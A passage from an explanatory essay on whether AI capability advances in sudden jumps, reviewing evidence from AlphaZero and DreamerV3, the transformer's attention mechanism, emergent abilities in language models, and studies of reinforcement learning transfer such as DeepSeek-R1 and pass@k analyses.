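AlphaZero appeared less than two months later and weakened the objection that the result covered only one game. MuZero weakened it further by learning Atari games without being given their rules. One reader of the exchange had suggested that it would favour Yudkowsky if AI systems became steadily more capable without becoming more complicated, and these results fit that pattern. But all 60 games give a clear score and allow practically unlimited practice, while a company choosing a new product may wait years to learn whether it chose well. Yudkowsky was right that a simple method can overtake human knowledge where it can generate its own experience, but this doesn't show how to build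 one system with broad abilities, as Hanson argued.

AlphaGo Zero also relied on more human knowledge than its name suggests. It used no knowledge of Go strategy, but its designers drew on decades of research into neural networks and search. Yudkowsky himself suggested that DeepMind's unusual expertise in combining existing ideas might explain why others could not easily build it.

### How far Go departed from its trend

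Christiano thought that Yudkowsky exaggerated the break in the trend. In their 2021 debate he estimated its size using Elo ratings, which measure relative skill. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them. Christiano put earlier progress in computer Go at about 200 points a year, and DeepMind's best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in about five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He attributed at least two of those years to more computing power during play, and thought that self-play exaggerates differences between very strong programs. He first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead, but settled on ten after working through the numbers.

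Even a ten-year jump in Go did not persuade Christiano that AI in general would advance in such jumps, because so little money had gone into Go. Zen, an earlier Go program, was mostly the work of one programmer. Rapid progress is to be expected when a large laboratory with far more computing power enters such a field. Christiano thought a similar jump was much less likely, though still possible, with the most powerful AI, because companies would already be spending enormous sums on it and pulling ahead would be hard.

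Yudkowsky questioned whether the measurements that made progress in Go look smooth had been chosen in hindsight. Christiano answered that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014. Yudkowsky also argued that the crucial technology might come from a neglected part of a well-funded industry, where one company could invest a billion dollars before anyone else had invested a hundred million.

AlphaZero's results give some support to Christiano's explanation. It scored 64% against Stockfish in chess, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 91% against Elmo in shogi, equivalent to about 400. Its lead was much smaller in chess, which researchers had worked on more than any other game. The comparison is rough, because strong chess players draw so often that their ratings stay closer together.

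AlphaZero may instead have been a jump in the number of games one method could master. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers this possibility but questions whether anyone had previously put much effort into increasing that number. If nobody had, forecasters could learn little from the jump about fields where many people are competing.

### DreamerV3: many tasks with one set of settings

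DreamerV3 extended this breadth beyond board and Atari games. Like MuZero, it learns a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and it uses those predictions to improve its behaviour. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, with a later version in *Nature* in 2025) reports that DreamerV3 mastered more than 150 tasks with the same hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. Earlier methods often needed experts to adjust these settings for each new kind of task.

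DreamerV3 was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build tools in a large three-dimensional world. However, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) describes DreamerV3 as succeeding only occasionally, perhaps because it remembers too little over long periods.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, that learns from recordings of Minecraft play without practising in the game itself. An experienced human player takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 uses one network for 20 tasks along the way, so what it learns for one task can help with another. These tasks all belong to one game, so success at them is not evidence that the network would learn chess or robot control any faster.

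The DreamerV3 paper describes a single model that learns across many domains as a goal for future research. DreamerV3 uses the same settings for 150 tasks, which saves researchers work but does not carry knowledge from one task to the next. None of the results from AlphaGo to Dreamer 4 establishes transfer between different domains.

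## The transformer and next-word prediction

AlphaZero and MuZero needed a separate network for each board game. Language models are much more general. By 2020, a single network could translate, answer questions and add numbers, although its developers had trained it only to predict the next word of a text. The network was a transformer, a design that researchers at Google had published in 2017.

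### Attention without recurrence

Until 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a summary of it as a list of numbers, which it updates after each word. The hundredth update needs the result of the ninety-ninth, so a computer can't work on both at once. Information from the first word can also affect the hundredth update only if it survives every update in between. A popular version, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), has extra parts that control what the summary keeps.

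Many recurrent networks also used attention, a calculation that takes information directly from other words, however far away they are. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, kept the attention and removed the recurrence. For each word, a transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the word's query with the keys of other words to find out how relevant they are, then mixes their values in proportion. For a whole text, the formula is

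Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*ₖ)*V*.

Each row of *Q*, *K* and *V* holds the query, key or value of one word. *QK*ᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, calculated by multiplying the query and the key number by number and adding the results. Each key contains *d*ₖ numbers. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

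A simplified example uses only the words "cat", "mouse" and "it" from the sentence "The cat chased the mouse because it was hungry". If the query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "cat", (1, 1, 0, 0) for "mouse" and (1, −1, 1, −1) for "it", the scores are 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. If the values are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), the weighted sum is (6.7, 2.4), so the network's new description of "it" contains mostly information about the cat. Without the division, "cat" would get 87% of the weight. Real keys are longer and their scores larger, so without the division nearly all the weight could fall on one word, which Vaswani and colleagues suspected would hinder learning.

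Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values. The original transformer ran eight attention calculations in parallel in each attention layer. It also added numbers that mark each word's position, because the attention formula does not depend on word order.

An attention layer can do this calculation for every word at the same time. A recurrent layer needs 1,000 sequential steps for a text of 1,000 words, while an attention layer needs the same small number of steps for a text of any length. A mask gives later words a weight of zero, so the network cannot use the word it has to predict. This allows it to train on every position in the text at once. However, doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of comparisons. A finished model also writes only one word at a time, since each new word depends on the last.

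The first results were good, but little about them suggested what would follow. In English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above the previous best. A smaller version also beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training on eight processors. Its training used about a third as much computation as the least demanding earlier system for which "Attention Is All You Need" gave a figure.

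### How prediction becomes a range of tasks

To train a language model, developers show it text and have it assign a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the probability the model gives to the right word rises from 25% to 50%, the loss on that word falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

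A model can predict some texts well only by doing a task. If a web page has a French sentence followed by its English translation, a model that can translate will predict the English words better. The same is true of questions followed by answers and sums followed by results. A user can then get a translation by giving the model the start of a document in which a translation would come next.

OpenAI's first model of this kind, GPT-1, still relied on fine-tuning with labelled examples, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts. GPT-2 could do several tasks without fine-tuning. GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, made it common to put a few worked examples in the prompt. A user might list three scrambled words with their solutions and then a fourth without one, and the network can often solve the fourth. OpenAI had not designed the network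 or its training to produce this ability, which is called in-context learning.

### Data and design in in-context learning

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this ability came from the transformer or from the text. The researchers replaced words with images of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence showed eight images with their labels and a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. In most experiments a character kept the same label throughout, so a network could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which the team called bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could find its label there instead of memorising it.

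The test used four examples each of two characters the network had never seen. One character was randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, so memorised labels were useless and guessing would be right half the time.

Transformers passed this test only if their training data contained bursty sequences and a large number of rare characters. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 helped, as did giving each character several possible labels, much as a word can have several meanings. The team was surprised that greater variation in how a character looked also helped. All these changes make memorising harder.

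Networks were usually good at either learning from the examples or remembering the training labels, but not both. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare. They did both best when a character's frequency was proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank from most to least common. Word frequencies in natural languages follow roughly the same rule.

The team then trained recurrent networks and LSTMs on the same sequences, with the same number of layers and weights as the transformer. None did better than chance, even after an extensive search for good settings. Because the training data stayed the same, this is the best evidence so far for Yudkowsky's claim that a design change can produce a new kind of generalisation. But transformers also failed when the data lacked the right properties. The experiments used small networks and one kind of task, so they do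 not prove that recurrent networks can never learn from examples.

### Changes that brought little

Researchers have proposed so many changes to the transformer since 2017 that, if useful small changes were common, they should have found many. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt dozens of these changes in one codebase for *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* and compared them with a standard transformer of 223 million weights. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were usually minor adjustments, used more weights or ran more slowly, or came from the codebase the team was using. To rule out mistakes, the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions. Six replied, and all confirmed the versions were correct.

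Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 20 newer configurations and models of 1.2 billion weights. Only two passed a strict statistical test for improvement on 12 benchmarks. With one of them, training broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion weights. The other, a one-line change to softmax, raised the average score from 48.3% to 49.2%.

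The only large effects in this study were harmful. Replacing softmax with a function that scores each word independently cut the average to 32.2%, although the loss rose by only 2.4%. A small change to the formula can therefore affect many abilities at once. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each modification, so some may be better than they appear. Both studies also started from a design that worked well, so easy improvements may already have run out, as Christiano would expect.

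### An advantage that grows with scale

Tests on small models can also miss a change whose value depends on how much computation developers use. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that the transformer was such a change. They measured how much less computation it needs than an LSTM to reach the same loss.

| Point of comparison | Computation saved by the transformer |
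|---|---|
| Weaker models in the experiments | 7.9 times |
| Stronger models in the experiments | 29 times |
| Typical leading models of 2017 | About 77 times |
| Typical leading models of 2023 (extrapolated) | 352 times |

The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster as computation increases. Above a floor that neither design can pass, the loss is roughly *A*/*C*ᵃ for an LSTM and *B*/*C*ᵇ for a transformer, where *C* is the amount of computation and *b* is larger than *a*. To reach the same loss, an LSTM therefore needs more computation than a transformer by a factor proportional to *C* raised to the power 1 − *a*/*b*, where *C* is the LSTM's computation. If *a* were 80% of *b*, a thousandfold increase in the LSTM's computation would make this factor about four times as large.

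Later improvements to the transformer did not show this pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues undid several of them together, the loss fell at nearly the same rate as before. They estimate that better algorithms made training 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and the amount of text contributed 3.7, and the other changes they counted contributed 2.6.

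These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, and a slight error in the rate at which the LSTM improves would considerably change the result for 2023. Researchers also know less about how to train large LSTMs well than large transformers. Other researchers had earlier estimated the total gain at 22,000 times, though one critic thinks that figure is about ten times too high.

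If the pattern holds, the transformer improved results far more than all the later refinements did, but only because developers kept increasing the computation. Someone who compared it with earlier designs on a small computer in 2017 would have seen a useful improvement and might not have guessed how much the advantage would grow with more computation.

The result also suggests that an LSTM could have matched a transformer's loss with much more compute. It is less clear that the LSTM would have matched the transformer's abilities. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, LSTMs never learned from examples given in context, and Zhao and colleagues found that models with almost the same loss can have very different scores.

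### Was the training narrow?

GPT-3 was probably trained on a wider variety of problems than any animal, even though its only objective was to predict the next word. Its training text covered chemistry, law, cookery, programming and thousands of other subjects, and a model has to learn some chemistry to predict the next word of a chemistry textbook well. GPT-3 can seem like a narrowly trained system that became broad if narrowness is measured by the number of objectives rather than the variety of problems.

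This makes language models a poor match for the second premise of Yudkowsky's argument, that natural selection shaped our ancestors on a narrow range of tasks. GPT-3's training data included text about metallurgy, which no ape ever practised. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) point out in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that developers do not explicitly include in training the tasks users set in prompts. Many of those tasks still occur in the training text, without a label.

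*Large Language Models and Emergence*, by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, distinguishes two ways for complex behaviour to arise, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). It can come from simple parts that follow simple rules, or from a system that has absorbed complicated material. A language model is the second kind, so an impressive answer may reflect its training text more than any reorganisation inside the network.

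Chan and colleagues' experiment with characters is a fairer test of narrow training, because the network saw only one kind of problem. It generalised to labelling characters it had never seen, but did not learn to do anything else. GPT-3's breadth seems to have needed both a method that can learn from examples and training text on almost every subject.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that researchers use "emergent" both for abilities that developers did not train for and for abilities that appear abruptly as models grow. Wei and colleagues use the second sense, calling an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from small models.

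Accuracy in adding three-digit numbers can rise sharply with model size. Berti and colleagues cite accuracies of 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. In another example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that a different design might help. Google's PaLM later passed the test with no major change of design, once it had grown to 540 billion weights.

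Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates the jump. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*⁵. When *p* rises from 50% to 70%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, and when *p* reaches 90%, the share reaches 59%. The two increases in *p* are equal, but the second looks like a breakthrough on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same effect for any test that turns a gradually changing score into a pass or a fail.

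Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many symbols were wrong, and the curves became much smoother. When they used more test questions, they found that small models that had scored zero on earlier tests were sometimes right.

Berti and colleagues are not convinced by this explanation, because a model that gives 2,724 for a sum whose answer is 9,724 has only one symbol wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks still show jumps on metrics that give partial credit. Wei and colleagues had considered the explanation in 2022 and found that the loss on several tasks improved before the scores did. They thought it incomplete, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer that could be partly right.

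*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested such tasks by measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct choice. Performance stayed at chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. When the biographies' share of the text was below a critical value, the model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that value it learned them, and the loss itself changed sharply at that point.

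A sudden jump in one model can be compatible with gradual progress overall. In a 2026 study summarised by Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (a different Zhao) trained 200 to 250 small transformers of each size from different random starting points. Near the critical size, the networks fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The chance of learning the task rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one model of each size would therefore see a sudden jump, or none, depending partly on luck.

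Sun and Wang (2025) examined thousands of published models and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. But their method averages over many kinds of model, and jumps at different model sizes can average out to a smooth curve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported jumps.

Both sides are partly right about forecasting. A user who needs a correct sum gains little from a model that gets four digits out of five right, so usefulness can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. But a forecaster who tracks that skill may be able to predict the jump. The dispute is also more about the effects of scale than of design, since the models compared mostly share one architecture.

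### Shallow patterns or general intelligence

In 2021, Yudkowsky judged GPT-3 to be broad but shallow because of how it learned. Training can store simple patterns in a network much faster than evolution can write them into genes, so a network can cover many subjects while lacking the deeper machinery that lets an animal's brain do more with fewer patterns.

Ngo thought there was no sharp line between memorising patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to store more patterns, a network has to find what they have in common and use some to infer others. When the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of the world. He admitted he had been closer to Yudkowsky's view before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky agreed that memorising more patterns requires more understanding, but doubted that the understanding of networks like GPT-3 could keep deepening, because earlier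 designs had run into limits and the transformer might too.

Chan and colleagues' results partly support Ngo. When memorising became harder, their transformers learned a procedure that also worked for new characters. But the two ways of learning competed, and some networks that had begun to use the examples later went back to relying on memory. The method a network learns depends on what the training data reward, so more memorising does not lead steadily to more general methods.

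Later models show much more depth than Yudkowsky's description of GPT-3 would suggest. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, scored 96.4% on a set of school mathematics problems, and that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% on doctoral-level science questions, higher than human experts scored. Those results are already old, but the standard design Zhao and colleagues used in 2026 is still a transformer with modest refinements, so the basic architecture has not hit the early limit that Yudkowsky thought possible.

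But o3's training also included reinforcement learning, so its success cannot show what next-word prediction can achieve by itself. A fairer test of the disagreement would be to train a large model only on next-word prediction, with one subject removed from its training text, and then give it problems from that subject.

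## Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

OpenAI trained o3 partly through reinforcement learning, a stage that developers add after next-word prediction. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. Most of the problems come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. If this training also improved skills far from those subjects, it would be the closest current test of Yudkowsky's claim, because a modest addition to training on narrow tasks would have had a broad effect. But next-word prediction has already exposed the model to almost every subject, so improvement elsewhere may come from abilities the model already had but seldom used.

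### How the method works

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero in this way. The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model, meaning it had learned only to predict text, and showed it no worked solutions. Each round of training has four steps.

1. **Sample.** The model writes 16 answers to the same question. Each contains some reasoning and a final result, and a random element makes the answers differ.
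2. **Check.** A program compares the result with the known solution, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program also rewards answers in the required format, but it does not judge the reasoning.
3. **Compare.** Each answer's reward *r*ᵢ becomes an advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), where the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards.
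4. **Update.** Training adjusts the weights so that the words in answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of each change keeps training stable, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct. The mean reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model can therefore learn only from problems it sometimes solves.

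Guo and colleagues repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average competitor's. Its answers also became much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, although nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work.

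Accuracy jumped at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words). The new limit probably explains the jump better than any sudden reorganisation in the network.

R1-Zero also did well on doctoral-level science questions, but this is weak evidence of transfer, because DeepSeek's training problems included 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Guo and colleagues made a better comparison when they tested an early version of R1, the model DeepSeek built for the public, before and after a stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, and its score on a broad test of academic knowledge rose from 74% to 84%. Its ability to follow detailed instructions hardly changed, and its score on a test of open-ended replies fell from 77% to 73%.

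### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined how far gains in mathematics carry over to other abilities. They compared more than 20 published models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved elsewhere. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or design did. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked answers, often lost some.

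These models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of the tests.

| Test | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
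| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Doctoral-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions within a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

The 11-point gain in programming is good evidence of transfer, since the training contained no programming problems. The gain in planning is harder to interpret, because both methods raised the score from about 11% to over 65%. This suggests that the base model may already have had much of the ability needed but failed to answer in the expected form.

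Low starting scores also distort the team's summary measure, the Transferability Index, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. For tests that need little reasoning, the index after reinforcement learning was 29%. But the score on questions within a conversation nearly tripled from its low base, and without that test the index would be about 5%. Mathematics training did little harm to the skills these tests measure, but it did not improve most of them much.

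Reinforcement learning may do less harm because the model learns from its own answers. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's choice of words much less than imitation did. In mathematics, they found that the words it affected most included logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Imitation also changed many words unrelated to the task.

### When the rules change

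A much smaller step is to keep the task and change one of its rules. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on a card game in which players combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. They also trained the model to follow a route using compass directions, then tested it with relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

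Reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the new card rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further supervised fine-tuning cut it to 3.4%. In the text version of the navigation task, the share of correct moves rose from 80.8% to 91.8% with reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% with fine-tuning. The pattern was the same in the image versions of both tasks.

The comparison is less one-sided than the paper's title suggests. The model needed some supervised fine-tuning to learn the format before reinforcement learning would work. The gain in the card game was also small, and in both tasks the model was still doing what it had practised. Chu and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can teach a model a rule flexibly enough that it can still apply the rule when the details change, but this is much less than competence in a new domain.

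*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) helps to separate learning a format from learning to reason. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, then tested it on 500 general mathematics problems. The base model scored 13%, largely because it did not put its answers in the form the test required. Imitation raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. Reinforcement learning therefore accounted for only 10 of the 52 points gained, and this gain is also transfer from one kind of mathematics to another.

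### Six domains of reasoning

To compare more distant tasks, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, collected 92,000 checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. In the simulation problems, a model must predict what a piece of code would do without running it, and in the table problems it must find and combine figures. For each domain, the team trained separate copies of two Qwen2.5 base models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, on 3,000 problems, then tested every copy in all six domains.

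The model's performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when it was trained on another domain. Its performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless it had practised them directly. Within mathematics and programming, scores also rose more on easier tests than on harder ones. The researchers think mathematics, programming and science improved so readily because base models have already seen a great deal of them, so almost any training in reasoning helps to bring that knowledge out. They did not vary the earlier training to test this.

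Published models trained on a narrower range of domains showed the same weakness. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 out of 100 on logic puzzles that involve working out, for example, who lives in which house. Cheng and colleagues trained a model of the same size on all six domains, including such puzzles, and it scored 39.4.

Narrow training can reduce performance in other domains. When the team kept only the harder mathematics problems, the model scored 21.7% rather than 15.8% on AIME, but 73.1% rather than 82.3% on a simple programming test. Training on an equal mixture of all six domains usually did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. Developers who want broad competence therefore have good reason to train on several domains rather than rely on one to improve the others.

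### Learning from simple games

The most surprising transfer result comes from tasks with almost no academic content. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models play noughts and crosses, a miniature form of poker and a simple trading game against copies of themselves, then tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, with the rest in science and general academic knowledge.

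| Model | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

Training on the poker game alone raised the smallest Qwen model's score to 43.4, so one tiny game was enough for nearly all the benefit. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7.

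Liu and colleagues suggest that games teach habits of reasoning that are also useful in mathematics. They used another language model to classify the reasoning in samples from late in training. By this classification, 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions involved reasoning case by case. Calculating expected values carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but 28% of solutions. This is reasonable because fewer mathematics problems call for it.

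The opponent also mattered. Playing against an opponent that moved at random did not improve reasoning, and fixed opponents helped only until the model had learned to exploit them. The results therefore do not come merely from practising the answer format or receiving rewards.

However, the last two models in the table had already had further training after next-word prediction, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. The games seem to help most when a model has not yet learned to use its reasoning ability. They may teach skills that ordinary further training also teaches, but with fewer resources.

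The experiment also included a small design change with a wide effect. The first player in a game often has an advantage, so a win means less for that player than for the second. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the results for each role in each game and measured each result against the matching average. Without this adjustment, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With it, the score rose from 40% to 47%. The adjustment takes only a few lines of code. It prevented training from failing, but it did not create the skills that training then improved.

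### How pass@k measures what a model can do

The main objection to these results is that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers test this with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

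1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

A hypothetical test has one easy problem and one hard one. Before training, a model solves the easy problem in 30% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After training, it solves the easy one in 90% and never solves the hard one. Its average pass@k would be as follows.

| Attempts allowed (*k*) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

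The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the original can solve more of the problems if it has enough chances.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and reasoning about images, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models solved more when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems on one mathematics test than its trained version. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

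With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had reached the answer through valid reasoning at least once. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a guessed program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

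Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. Six slightly different versions of the reinforcement learning algorithm produced similar results. Imitating a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve, because the stronger model's solutions contained methods that the weaker model lacked.

### Gains from almost no information

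Cheng and colleagues describe work in which other researchers greatly improved models' reasoning by training on a single example, by giving rewards at random, and even by rewarding answers they knew to be wrong. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the ability it brings out must already be in the model. These methods work well on Qwen models but much less well on several other families. Most of the evidence for transfer also comes from Qwen models, so the transfer results may not hold equally for models with different earlier training.

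*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) adds to the evidence that reinforcement learning draws on abilities a model already has. The researchers varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. They found that training on ordinary chat prompts, with a second network scoring the replies, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with a program checking the answers. Much of the improvement is therefore unlikely to come from learning new mathematical methods.

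Guo and colleagues partly agree, writing that base models have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", which suitable problems and a reliable check can unlock. DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a large amount of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero may therefore have relearned habits of reasoning that were already in that data.

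### The case for new abilities

The pass@k results vary across models and tasks. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the comparison on AIME problems, their 7-billion-weight base model caught up with the trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the 32-billion-weight base model did not catch up within the range they tested. On the logic puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models did not. Changing the randomness of the answers also changed the pass@k curves, so Cheng and colleagues advise caution in treating pass@k as the limit of what a model can do. Yue and colleagues had also adjusted the randomness, but in their tests the base models still outperformed the trained ones.

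Longer training may matter as well. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. According to Cheng and colleagues, another 2025 experiment found that prolonged training produced strategies that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, especially in domains where it was initially weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order, or curriculum.

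Ordering problems from easy to hard could help because the model needs some successful answers to learn from. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has about a 0.2% chance of containing a success, so the model will almost never learn from that problem. If it first practises on easier problems and its success rate rises to one in 20, the chance becomes 56%. Each stage trains only abilities within the model's reach, but a series of stages might let it solve problems that were far out of reach at the start.

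Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability in practice, because a task with many steps, like a long sum, fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each of ten steps right half the time completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts. The two models look alike on a pass@k test with thousands of attempts, but only the second is useful to someone who cannot check thousands of results. Yue and colleagues are right about where the correct solutions came from, but their measure understates how much the training changed the model.

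However, the evidence for new abilities and the evidence for broad transfer come mostly from different findings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training seemed to create new skill in logic puzzles, but only when the model practised logic. Mathematics and programming improved after practice in other domains, but those gains seem to come more from abilities the model already had. Neither result shows a small stage of narrow training creating new abilities across many domains, which Yudkowsky's argument would require.

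### Is the change still small?

The stage that produced R1-Zero was small by several measures. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, together they would have contained about 210 billion tokens, 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on. The stage's computing power would be a larger percentage of that used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, because the model had to write each answer before learning from it. Guo and colleagues estimated that the stage cost $202,000, assuming each chip rented for $2 an hour.

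Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning and extended it to many kinds of task. The basic procedure still takes few lines of code, but it is no longer a small change when measured by computation, and the training is no longer narrow.

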